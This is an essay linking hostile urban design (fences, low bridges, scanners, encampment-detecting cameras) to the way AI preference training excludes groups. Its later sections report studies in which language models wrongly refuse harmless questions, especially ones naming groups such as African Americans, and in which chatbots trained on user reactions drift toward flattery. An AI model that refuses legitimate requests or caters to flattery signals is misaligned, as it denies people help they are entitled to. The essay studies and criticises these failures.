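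Until May 2014, a fence about ten feet high separated public housing in New Haven, Connecticut, from the suburb of Hamden. Hamden had put it up in the 1950s to keep out crime. Some tenants lived three miles from a Hamden shopping centre, but they had to take two buses 7.7 miles around the fence to buy groceries there, a trip of up to two hours. Most of the tenants were Black and most Hamden residents were white. In 2012, Hamden residents were still warning that opening the fence would bring robberies and traffic.

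Schindler gives several reasons why the law seldom deals with cases like this. American discrimination claims often require proof of intent to discriminate, and planners can usually point to traffic or safety. Judges and lawmakers also tend not to think of a street layout as regulation, so they don't examine it as they would a written rule with the same effect. Even if they did, she thinks current legal doctrine would be inadequate. In 1974 Memphis closed a street between a white neighbourhood and a mostly Black one, at the request of white residents. Supporters said the closure would reduce traffic and noise and make the area safer, much the same reasons Dayton later gave for its gates. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge, calling the closure a "slight inconvenience". Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented and said it sent Black residents a "powerful symbolic message".

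The law can help here. Hamden agreed to take down its fence after New Haven's housing authority threatened a civil rights suit. But by then the fence had stood for about sixty years, and someone had to be able to afford a lawyer. Schindler suggests that legislators could pass a law like the Americans with Disabilities Act for design that excludes by race or class, or make such exclusion part of environmental reviews.

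### Robert Moses's low bridges

The most famous example of exclusion by design is on Long Island. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's public building in the mid-twentieth century, built parkways to a new public park at Jones Beach. According to his biographer, Robert Caro, Moses ordered the bridges over the parkways to be too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Poor people and Black people, who relied most on buses, would have trouble getting to the beach. Schindler adds that Moses vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

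The sociologist Bernward Joerges questioned this story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He argued that the parkways were closed to buses and lorries anyway, that low bridges were normal on such roads, and that buses could reach the beach by other routes. Caro's evidence for the motive came largely from one of Moses's aides, who was remembering decisions from decades before. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella found that Moses's bridges on the Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of about nine feet, against roughly ten on two older parkways north of the city. This gives Caro some support, though either height would have stopped a twelve-foot bus.

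If exclusion requires intent, the case against the bridges depends on whether the aide's account is true. Rosenberger cares about effects, and judging those requires knowing what the bridges added to a rule that already kept buses off the road. They may have added nothing at the time, but a later government could repeal the rule quickly, while raising dozens of bridges would take years and a lot of money. The railway veto has received less attention, although it probably did more to keep people from the beach, because it removed a route that didn't depend on the parkways.

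The story is therefore weak evidence that Moses designed the bridges out of prejudice, although he may well have done so. It also shows that a court could learn little about a designer's motive from the height of a bridge. Historians have studied Moses's career in great detail and still disagree about his motive. The official who chose the benches in Luleå will never be studied that closely, so that official's motive would be even harder to establish.

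### Do the devices make anyone safer?

There is very little evidence that defensive architecture makes people safer. De Fine Licht found few empirical studies of it, and the evidence he cites in its favour is mostly indirect. Researchers have recorded more crime in places where people often beg, but that doesn't show that begging causes the crime, or that a sloping bench would reduce it. Skateboarders injure themselves less in skate parks than on city pavements, but metal studs on a ledge only reduce injuries if skateboarders move to a park rather than to another ledge. He also suggests that bus-stop benches nobody can sleep on might lead people to safer places such as shelters, but says that this too needs testing. Rosenberger, writing six years later from the opposite side, still saw a need for empirical work.

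Critics of the devices have limited evidence too. Some homeless people in England have told interviewers that such designs move them on and make them feel insignificant. Their accounts are believable, but interviews can't show how common or lasting the harm is. De Fine Licht asks whether people who can no longer sleep on benches become more likely to break into buildings for shelter, but he has no data on that either.

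The gates in Five Oaks have a better record than any bench or spike, but they were installed alongside police raids and months of meetings, so we can learn little from them about hardware that a property manager installs alone. An owner who installs spikes is therefore imposing a definite loss on a few people for a benefit that nobody has measured.

### San José's cameras

In December 2023, San José, California, began sending out a car with about half a dozen cameras to test whether AI could tell which parked cars and RVs had people living in them. According to Governing's 2024 article *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?*, four companies ran the footage through their own systems. The city was also considering using AI to look for tents. It had about 6,300 homeless residents, around 70% of whom lived outdoors or in vehicles.

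City officials said they wanted to know where to send outreach workers, and that they weren't sharing information with the police during the trial. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". He was also pushing to end encampments and restrict RV parking. One advocate feared the cameras would speed up towing, which can leave people without their documents, medication and shelter. Tami Rule, who moved into an RV with her husband after a fire destroyed their apartment, worried most about strangers looking at the belongings they kept outside it. She said she wouldn't mind if the footage helped somebody understand what living in a camper was like.

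One company's software looked for litter on the road, rows of RVs and objects such as a coffee maker on a dashboard. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's own report, gives an accuracy of 97% for potholes, 88% for trash and debris, 70% for RVs and only 12.5% for lived-in vehicles. It defines the pothole figure as a true positive rate, the share of real potholes that the system found, but does not define the others. If 12.5% is also a true positive rate, the system missed seven out of eight lived-in vehicles. If it is the share of flagged vehicles that were lived in, seven out of eight flags were wrong, and an outreach worker or a tow truck might have gone to the wrong vehicle.

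The city dropped encampment detection from the trial because of limited capacity and privacy concerns. Nover's *Can AI fix your city?* says the city also gave up plans to collect data on vehicles used as shelter, after opponents objected. But the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the AI could detect, so the city's position on these vehicles is less clear. A second phase has since moved on to bike lanes, pavements and illegal dumping. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* says the system found nearly 70% of problems before residents reported them, and mentions neither encampments nor lived-in vehicles in the results.

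Dropping a category doesn't guarantee that the system won't affect the people in it. The Department of Transportation's summary records a concern that the trash detector could mistake encampments for debris. StateScoop lists mattresses among the hazards found in the second phase, and a mattress on the street may be rubbish or somebody's bed. If the system reports a bed as dumping, a cleaning crew may throw it away, even though the software wasn't set up to detect homeless people.

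That makes human checking important. Arias, writing for US Ignite, a non-profit that helped the city, reports that residents who answered a survey were comfortable with the technology only if people oversaw it. Yet the caption to a diagram of the planned system in the same article says no human will need to verify what the AI "sees".

People living in RVs faced removal whether or not the cameras were used to find them. San José Spotlight's *RV bans in San Jose reduce vehicles on streets by 60%* reports that the council tightened its rules near schools in April 2024, before temporary bans began elsewhere. In Rosenberger's terms, the cameras would have been another part of an existing agenda.

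### What carries over to learned systems

San José's detector learned from images, not preference data, but its treatment of encampments resembles a language model's refusal of harmless requests. In both cases, the people who benefit may never notice what others lose. Rosenberger observes that someone who would never sleep on a bench sees an armrest as just an armrest. Likewise, a user whose questions always get answers has no reason to think about the questions that are refused, because those refusals happen in other people's conversations.

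A bench and a language model can both exclude people without a guard. A guard who tells a man to leave a doorway can change his mind on hearing that the man is waiting for an ambulance, but spikes keep the man out whatever his reason. A language model can at least respond to an explanation, and a user who rephrases a refused request may get an answer, which helps people who know how to rephrase it and have the patience to try.

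Hostile architecture and AI safety measures also both harm people they weren't aimed at, because they respond to something that merely tends to accompany the danger. The Mosquito's high-pitched tone affects anyone young enough to hear it, however they behave. A seat sloped to stop people sleeping on it is also useless to a man with a bad hip. Similarly, the word "kill" can lead an AI model to refuse a programmer's question about a Python process.

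The comparison is weaker for intention. Somebody chose the armrests, even if only because that bench was the cheapest, and a journalist can ask the buyer why. Training can produce a rule that no developer chose or even knows about. Developers still choose the data and the tests, so they are responsible for more than they intended, but a court looking for intent might find none. Rosenberger's attention to effects therefore applies to learned systems better than the legal tests Schindler criticises do.

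Software is also much easier to change than concrete. Hamden's fence stood for about sixty years, while San José took encampments off its list in little more than a year. Mistakes in a learned system should therefore be easier to correct, provided somebody finds them. Anyone can photograph a row of spikes, as people in London did, but a refusal usually appears only in one person's conversation. An update can also add a new exclusion overnight, with no construction for neighbours to notice.

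The largest difference is scale. De Fine Licht could defend a divided bench partly because it closes off only one small spot and leaves the rest of the city open. A widely used model applies the same learned rule in every conversation, and many companies may build their services on it. Someone it wrongly refuses at a bank's help desk may get the same refusal from a landlord or a clinic, so de Fine Licht's defence of the bench would not apply to the model.

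## Comparing who is affected with whose judgments were collected

Because refusals are mostly private, developers have to seek out the people their safety measures burden. An easy first step is a coverage comparison, which lists everyone the system affects beside everyone whose judgments shaped it. A team can make one before it trains anything.

### Making the two lists

The first list should include people who never use the system. At the apartment entrance with the camera and loudspeaker, the users are the residents, but the camera also films visitors, couriers and the people who sleep in the doorway, and the warnings may wake someone across the street. If a landlord uses a chatbot to answer enquiries, the list should include the applicants who write to it, the tenants it mentions in its answers, and anyone who gave up after a refusal. People who gave up are easy to forget because they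 stop appearing in the usage records.

The second list contains the raters and the people who wrote the policies, such as the instructions for raters or the rules about what to refuse. If an AI model does the judging, the list also includes whoever wrote its principles.

The developer then marks each affected group as present, outvoted or absent. To tell a present group from an outvoted one, the developer needs a record of who made which choice. The groups should be narrow enough that their members face the same burden. "Disabled people" is too broad a group when assessing a body scanner, which causes trouble for someone who can't raise both arms but not for someone who is deaf. The subject of the ratings also matters, because a Muslim rater who only compared recipes has given no judgment on which questions about Islam a model should answer.

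Often nobody recorded who the raters were, or the records stayed private. The published preference data from Anthropic's 2022 assistant contain about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the data don't link choices to individual annotators. When such information is missing, the developer should mark a group "unknown", not "present". Even if Anthropic had picked its 115 annotators at random, the chance of picking nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population would have been 0.99^115, or about 31%.

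A developer can narrow down who the original raters were from recruitment records, which may show their countries and languages. For example, a project that hired only English speakers has no raters who speak only Hindi. The developer can also recruit a small new panel whose members voluntarily describe themselves, ask them to judge a sample of the old comparisons, and see where they disagree with the recorded choices. If the developer instead guesses the original raters' identities from their names or writing style, a wrong guess could mark an absent group as present.

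### Airport body scanners

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sped up its installation of full-body scanners after a man boarded a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with plastic explosives in his underwear. Metal detectors miss such explosives, so the agency had good reason to want the scanners. *Aviation Security* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the scanners worked. An officer pressed a blue or pink button, depending on whether the passenger looked male or female, and the software searched for objects under the clothing. Any alarm appeared on a generic outline of a body, showing the officer where to pat the passenger down.

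Transgender passengers could set off alarms at the chest or groin because their bodies did not match the button or they wore a prosthesis. Officers also told GAO that the scanners could not handle coarse hair or heavy braids. In a 2019 investigation, ProPublica spoke to Black women who had come to expect a hair search whenever they flew. Complaints of racial discrimination in these searches rose from 73 in 2017 to 105 in 2018, although most people who wrote to ProPublica had not known they could complain. TSA would not say whether it had ever found a weapon in a passenger's hair.

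The scanners did not classify anyone by race. A white woman told ProPublica that officers searched her hair only when she left it curly. But thick and braided hair is more common among Black women, so they were searched more often. In June 2019 testimony published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, a civil rights lawyer described the scanners as "purportedly race-neutral" technology that disproportionately harmed Black people. About a quarter of TSA's screeners were Black at the time, but this made little difference because the procedures required every officer to search wherever the machine gave an alarm.

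A coverage comparison from 2022 might have looked like this. "Outvoted" here means that TSA had heard a group's complaint and kept the practice, because TSA had no pooled ratings in which a group could literally lose a vote.

| People affected | Burden | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who rarely set off an alarm | Little delay | Present |
| Transgender passengers | Pat-downs of the chest or groin | Outvoted |
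| Black women with natural or braided hair | Hair searches | Outvoted |
| Sikhs who wear turbans | Extra screening in view of other passengers | Outvoted |
| Wheelchair users who can't use the scanner | A pat-down, sometimes after a long wait for an officer of the same gender | Outvoted |
| People who stopped flying to avoid searches | Loss of air travel | Absent |

TSA had consulted people through its Disability and Multicultural Coalition, which had more than 400 member organisations and met every quarter. Three of the seven organisations GAO interviewed said the TSA branches they dealt with were receptive. Four said the agency had taken some useful steps but had made no meaningful changes to address their long-standing concerns.

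TSA had not measured the burden either. It did not collect figures across all airports on how many alarms the scanners gave, where on the body they occurred, how many pat-downs followed, or who received them. It observed alarms and pat-downs at a sample of airports each year, but had not designed these observations to compare groups of passengers. Officials cited limited resources, privacy and doubts about the reliability of the data, though staff at two airports thought some of the missing figures would be feasible to collect. GAO had to rely on interviews, which it said could not be generalised. Officers in all 12 of its discussion groups had seen frequent alarms for transgender passengers, religious headwear or coarse hair. Their accounts are good evidence of a problem, but they don't establish how often the scanners gave alarms for any group.

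By then, TSA (2022) had announced that it had $18.6 million to finish and install new software, which would replace the blue and pink buttons with a single one. TSA expected the software to cut false alarms by 50%, according to its advice page for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*. In early tests at two airports, the new software led to more groin pat-downs, but officials told GAO that they had fixed this and that later tests showed no significant increase. By June 2023 the software was running at about 340 airports. In its updates since the report, GAO says that half as many passengers at about 20 selected airports received a pat-down as in the previous year's assessment.

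This is a large improvement, and probably most passengers benefited. But an overall rate can halve while one group gains nothing. Suppose officers pat down 40% of passengers in a group that makes up 5% of all passengers, and 10% of everybody else. The overall rate is 11.5%. If the rate for everybody else drops to about 4% and the group's stays at 40%, the overall rate falls to about 5.8%. TSA has since compared screening times for passengers with and without disabilities, but its sample of disabled passengers was small. GAO recommended that TSA assess whether its screening complies with its own anti-discrimination policies, and still lists that recommendation as open.

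### Whether companies consult the people they affect

Private developers have also begun to consult more people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 interview, survey and observational studies of people who build AI systems. Before 2022, practitioners often recognised that they should involve users, but the studies found little evidence that they did. Since 2023, more studies have described companies asking users to test products and look for failures, or using their complaints in audits.

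Most of this consultation happens late, after a team has settled a product's main features, and often indirectly, through staff such as user researchers. Users can then report faults, but they have little say over what the product is for or what counts as harm. Besides users, companies mostly consult experts, such as doctors, and the annotators they pay to label data. People who are affected by a system but don't use it are not among the groups most commonly consulted. Some companies may consult them anyway, and experts may speak up for them, as Dayton's fire and traffic officials did for people outside Five Oaks.

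Policy authors are also a poor stand-in for the public. The review describes a survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public cared more about safety and privacy. A team that relies on its own priorities may therefore misjudge even the majority's priorities. The evidence is limited, since only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. It also stops in August 2025, and practice may have changed since.

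### Reweighting the raters

Once a developer knows that a group is underrepresented, the easiest fix is to give its raters more weight. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people a system affects but only 10 of its 1,000 raters. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the affected people divided by its share of the raters. For this group the weight is 10% / 1% = 10, and for everyone else it is 90% / 99%, or about 0.91. During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weight of the person who made it. If everyone made the same number of comparisons, the group has a tenth of the total weight instead of a hundredth.

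Unequal weights make the pooled result less precise. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted raters who would give a result of the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 10 × 100 for the group and about 990 × 0.83 for the others, or roughly 1,818. Dividing 1,000,000 by 1,818 gives about 550, so the developer has paid 1,000 raters but gets the precision of about 550 equally weighted ones.

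The estimate of the group's own view still depends on ten people. If seven of them prefer a response, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group that prefers it runs from about 40% to 89%, and weighting cannot narrow it. One careless rater would move the group's result by ten percentage points. With 100 randomly chosen members and the same 70% result, the interval would be about 60% to 78%. Recruiting the extra 90 people would also bring every weight close to 1 and raise the effective sample size to about 1,089.

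If no rater belongs to the group, the weight calculation divides by zero, and the developer has no judgments to weight. When weights can be calculated, they correct only the group's share. A group with 10% of the weight can still lose every disagreement with the other 90%, and whether it should ever prevail has to be decided in the rules for combining judgments. The developer also needs to know the group's size, which a census can provide for groups defined by age or sex, but probably not for people who sleep in doorways.

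### Recruiting the missing raters

Researchers have built several preference datasets to include people whom earlier datasets missed. The table compares PRISM, Community Alignment and LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces).

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Where the raters came from | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | Online workers born in 75 countries | Chatbot answers, often on values or controversial topics |
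| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Chatbot answers, two-thirds of them not in English |
| LIVS | 18 | 37,710 | Community organisations in Montreal | Generated images of public spaces |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants first described themselves and their values, giving their ethnicity and religion in their own words. They then talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a slider, which records which answer someone prefers and how strongly. For Britain and the United States, the researchers recruited samples that roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity.

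They used these profiles to test what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew samples of participants, let each sample pick its favourite among 21 language models, and checked how other people had rated that model. When only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over chose, people outside the group tended to do worse. In one American comparison, letting 100 white people choose seemed, if anything, to give the whole population a better average result than letting 100 representative people choose. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore have preferred the white panel, even though its choices left non-white participants worse off.

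PRISM still overrepresents white, Western and educated people, and all its participants speak English. Its models date from 2023, so the rankings are out of date, but the effect of who chooses depends less on which models are compared.

Recruiting more raters does not help if none of the available answers is one they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose among those, and the data will not show what that person wanted. Even if the doorway sleepers could rate the clips, they could only choose among silence, a light, a warning or a guard, and nobody would learn that they wanted the address of an open shelter.

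To see how common this is, the researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers selected to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. On average, a set of four answers from one model included one with traditional values 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

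The researchers also trained models to favour each set of values. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that training can pick up such differences but doesn't show whether real users were happier. The researchers used the same method to write varied answers for Community Alignment. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the answers, so others can see directly how far raters disagree.

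In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) go further in letting participants decide what to measure. They worked for two years with 30 Montreal organisations, including groups for disabled people, immigrants and women. Participants came up with 634 ideas about good public spaces and reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of images, each time on three criteria chosen at random. Because safety and inclusivity have separate scores, a rater can say that one square looks safer and another more inclusive. People with mobility difficulties typically gave lower scores for accessibility or safety.

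Much of this detail was lost in training. The researchers fine-tuned an image generator with a method that accepts only a preferred and a rejected image, so they took a majority vote across each rater's criteria. If a rater found the left image safer but the right one more comfortable and more inclusive, the training data recorded only a preference for the right one.

In 2,200 new comparisons, raters preferred the fine-tuned model in 32% and the original in 14%, and were neutral in about half. Neutral answers were especially common for inclusivity and diversity. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that includes the project, attributes them partly to relevant cues being missing from some images. This is plausible, since a picture of a square can show a ramp but not whether a guard will tell you to leave. Developers may learn more about that kind of exclusion by asking people what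 has happened to them than by showing them pictures.

### Whom a recruit can speak for

One could object that 18 people cannot represent Montreal, and that one wheelchair user cannot represent all wheelchair users. The LIVS results give this objection some support. Some annotators with mobility difficulties were more likely to favour the fine-tuned model, but one participant with a disability favoured it by a smaller margin. Two people who joined after the main workshops had no clear preference between the models. This may be chance, but perhaps the workshops had taught the others to look at streets differently from people who never attended. Recruiting through organisations also misses people who don't belong to any.

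One passenger can establish that braids set off a scanner's alarm, but estimating how often this happens requires a large sample, chosen as randomly as possible. Accepting a burden on behalf of other people requires a mandate from them, which being hired to rate images does not provide. Developers can therefore use recruits' judgments as evidence, but not as the group's consent. They should recruit through several routes and publish how much members of a group disagree, because a single average would hide those differences.

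Recruits may also have little power over what happens to their answers. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026), LIVS's lead author, distinguishes supplying data from having standing to contest a system's categories and how it combines judgments. The Montreal participants had unusual influence over the categories, but the training method still forced their answers into a single vote. Mushkani accepts that any model has to simplify and thinks this is legitimate if developers limit the system's scope, explain their reasons, record dissent and let affected people appeal or seek changes.

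Some people will remain out of reach, such as next year's tenants or a man who has already left the doorway. An outreach worker who knew him can describe what he lost. The developer should use that description, but keep his group marked as absent and note that the evidence is second-hand.

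## Tracing how the cost enters a learned system

A learned system can come to harm a group, for example through a refusal or a loudspeaker warning, in at least five ways, even if members of that group took part in its development. Developers may never record the harm, or they may train the system on data in which the group appears mainly as a threat. The reward model may predict the group's preferences badly, or a larger group may override those preferences when developers pool everyone's judgments. People who have a bad experience may also stop using the system, leaving it with less and less data about them.

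### Nobody records the cost

Suppose the software at the apartment entrance has two settings. The strict one plays a warning whenever someone sits down in the doorway, and the lenient one leaves people alone unless they try to force the door. Each of 1,000 residents gains 0.01 from the strict setting, while 50 people who would have slept there lose 1 each. The residents gain 10 in total and the sleepers lose 50, so the strict setting causes a net loss of 40.

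The residents' choices reflect only the gain of 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.01 means that a resident picks the strict setting about 50.25% of the time. Distinguishing this preference from chance would take roughly 160,000 comparisons, but some preference datasets are that large. Once the reward model has learned the difference, software that always picks the higher-scoring setting will choose strict every time. It will do so whether each sleeper loses 0.1, 1 or 1,000, even though the total for both groups is negative when that loss exceeds 0.2.

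Wojtowicz and colleagues write the welfare a model produces as a weighted sum of the benefits each person gets from its decisions once it is in use. Training on residents alone amounts to giving every sleeper a weight of zero. The problem remains for people who object to adding up different people's gains and losses, because any rule that gives the sleepers' loss some importance needs a record of it.

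Commercial chatbots also learn from signals that cover only their users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji. Users give one to about 0.1% of replies. The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them none, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat.

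If a user reacts with a heart to a cruel message that the chatbot wrote about a neighbour, the training data records the heart but not the neighbour's reaction. Training on hearts can also discourage the chatbot from protecting the neighbour, since users tend not to reward refusals, even appropriate ones. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples but had little success, so they relied on a separate safety reward to correct the problem. That reward protects the neighbour only if its annotators treated cruel messages like this one as violations. This is evidence that a large company has trained on a signal that leaves out outsiders' losses, but not that outsiders were harmed.

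User signals are an imperfect guide even to what users want. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a project to improve chatbots already in use, reports that people rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team did not train directly on these signals and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

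A developer can look for unrecorded harm by imagining that the harm to outsiders doubled and asking which of the company's numbers would change. At the apartment entrance, none of them would change, and residents' ratings would stay high. The only sign of trouble would come from outside the system, perhaps from an outreach worker or a local newspaper.

### The group becomes a warning sign

If a group's name appears mostly in attacks, a model in safety training may come to refuse innocent questions that contain it.

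Chehbouni and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset by counting 50 identity terms such as "Muslim" and "young". They also examined the quality of the data and what models learned from it. Developers had already used the dataset to train more than 200 models. About 73% of the dataset is ordinary requests for help, with many words about food, such as "oregano" and "squash". The harmless part has far more slurs and words about crime.

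Anthropic's crowdworkers decided for themselves what counted as harm. Most asked the model about racism, violence or crime, but one asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. All of these attempts had the same weight in the data.

The researchers then checked whether the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful were acceptable. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then used them to label a random 10% of the choices, about 4,200. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for a good reason or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model malfunctioned by repeating the question, producing nonsense or saying that it didn't understand. The other 43.7% were harmful but had been chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled the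 replies themselves and read each conversation only once, so another team might get somewhat different percentages, but would probably still find that most of the chosen replies weren't acceptable.

A "chosen" reply can therefore still be bad. Doctors' preferences have a similar weakness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined about 5,200 comparisons of medical answers and found that in 46%, clinicians had rated the preferred answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. Most of these cases were ties, and the preferred answer was rated lower in only 4%.

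To see what models learn from the Anthropic data, Chehbouni's team trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. The team chose these small, older models because a newer one would have had safety training from its developer, and nobody could have told which of its refusals came from this dataset. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They made one version of each model from the helpful part alone, one from the full dataset, and one from a filtered dataset that excluded examples whose prompts contained any of the 50 identity terms.

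| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

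Training on the harmless part clearly led the models to refuse prompts, including many safe ones. The researchers then inserted each of the 50 identity terms into each of 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The wording around the term was the same, so the term must have made the difference. These refusals were often clumsy. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of this model's replies, often in a statement that it didn't understand, as in many of the chosen replies in its training data.

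After filtering, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts for almost every identity term. This fits the idea that the model had learned to treat these terms as signs of an unsafe prompt, but it doesn't prove it. The filtered GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so it may have become less likely to refuse anything. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. A comparison that removed the same number of examples at random would help separate the effect of the identity terms from the effect of having less safety data.

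The team also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a general benchmark for learning from preferences, or cited the work as background. About half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as a consequence of making models safe, whereas Anthropic had described it as a possible limitation of its data. A researcher who believes that safety always reduces helpfulness has little reason to investigate why a model won't answer a harmless question about Hispanic people.

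Newer models have more varied training, so they are unlikely to match GPT-2's 92%. But the same test works on any model. A tester changes only the group named in a harmless prompt and checks whether that changes how often the model answers.

### The reward model fits the group worse

A reward model can also work badly for a group that wants the same answers as everyone else. If the group's way of writing is rare in the training data, errors on it add little to the average training penalty, so the model may score a good answer too low when someone phrases the question that way.

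In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. They used rule-based software to translate all three from mainstream English into African American Language, then checked how often 17 reward models still gave the preferred reply the higher score.

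All 17 models did worse on the translated text. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, from about 78% to 74%, which means nearly a fifth more errors. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

The errors could make a chatbot either too permissive or too cautious. When a prompt asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but when the translation left out the word "is", it preferred a reply that gave a PIN. Another model switched from preferring a reply that suggested seeing a health professional to preferring one that offered to interpret the user's blood test. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, a third model preferred a sympathetic reply, but for the translated version it preferred a flat refusal, which would exclude that user from help.

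Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models favored one variety of English over the other. On the translated items, all 17 gave higher scores to mainstream English. Results were mixed on real writing, a set of 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, which people had rewritten in mainstream English. Six models significantly favored the mainstream versions, nine favored the originals, and two showed no clear preference. These texts were not replies to anything, so the models scored them with an empty prompt, which is unusual for reward models. The mixed result is still a good reason to doubt that every model penalizes the dialect as such.

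Translation is the main weakness of the accuracy result. Speakers rated the translation rules highly for preserving meaning (4.69 out of 5) but only moderately for producing natural text (3.01 out of 5), so some of the 4-point drop in accuracy may reflect awkward sentences rather than the dialect. The result also depends on the assumption that the preferred reply stayed the same after translation, but speakers of African American Language were not asked which reply they wanted. The result is good evidence that changing the form of English lowers accuracy, but weaker evidence of how far the models depart from what speakers want.

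Those wishes may not be obvious. When the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the same dialect. This is not clearly a harm, since speakers of African American Language in a study cited by Mire's team rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer would have to ask people which they prefer.

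To check for a poor fit, developers can take questions on which a group agrees with everyone else and compare the reward model's accuracy on the group's wording with its accuracy on the usual wording. If the model is less accurate on the group's wording, more examples of the group's writing should help.

### The group loses when judgments are pooled

Suppose the 50 people from the doorway join the 1,000 residents as raters, and everyone makes the same number of comparisons and always picks the setting that is better for them. The strict setting then wins about 95% of the comparisons. The data now show that some people object, but not how much they would lose.

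Real choices are less consistent, and under the Bradley-Terry formula this gives more weight to people with more at stake. Residents who gain only 0.01 choose almost at random, while sleepers who lose 1 pick the lenient setting 73% of the time. The strict setting then wins only 49.1% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores the lenient one slightly higher. The extra weight is limited, though, because nobody can choose the lenient setting more than 100% of the time. If each resident gains 0.2 and each sleeper loses 10, the strict setting wins 52% of the comparisons, even though it leaves the two groups together 300 worse off.

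*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) covers the general case in which a reward model lacks information that influenced people's choices, such as who they are. It proves that, with unlimited data, a pooled reward model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an option's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another option on the list. If people instead gave honest scores on a common scale, ordinary regression would learn the average benefit of each option, and the sleepers' larger losses would count in full.

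Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users have wealthy parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Training on everyone's feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, while poorer students may not find out how they could afford to study.

A Borda count can produce a compromise. Suppose 60% of raters rank a warning first, a light second and doing nothing third, while 40% rank the light first, doing nothing second and the warning third. The warning wins 60% of its comparisons. The light wins 40% against the warning and 100% against doing nothing, an average of 70%, so it comes first even though most raters prefer the warning. If the larger group grows to 70%, the warning averages 70% and the light 65%, so the warning comes first.

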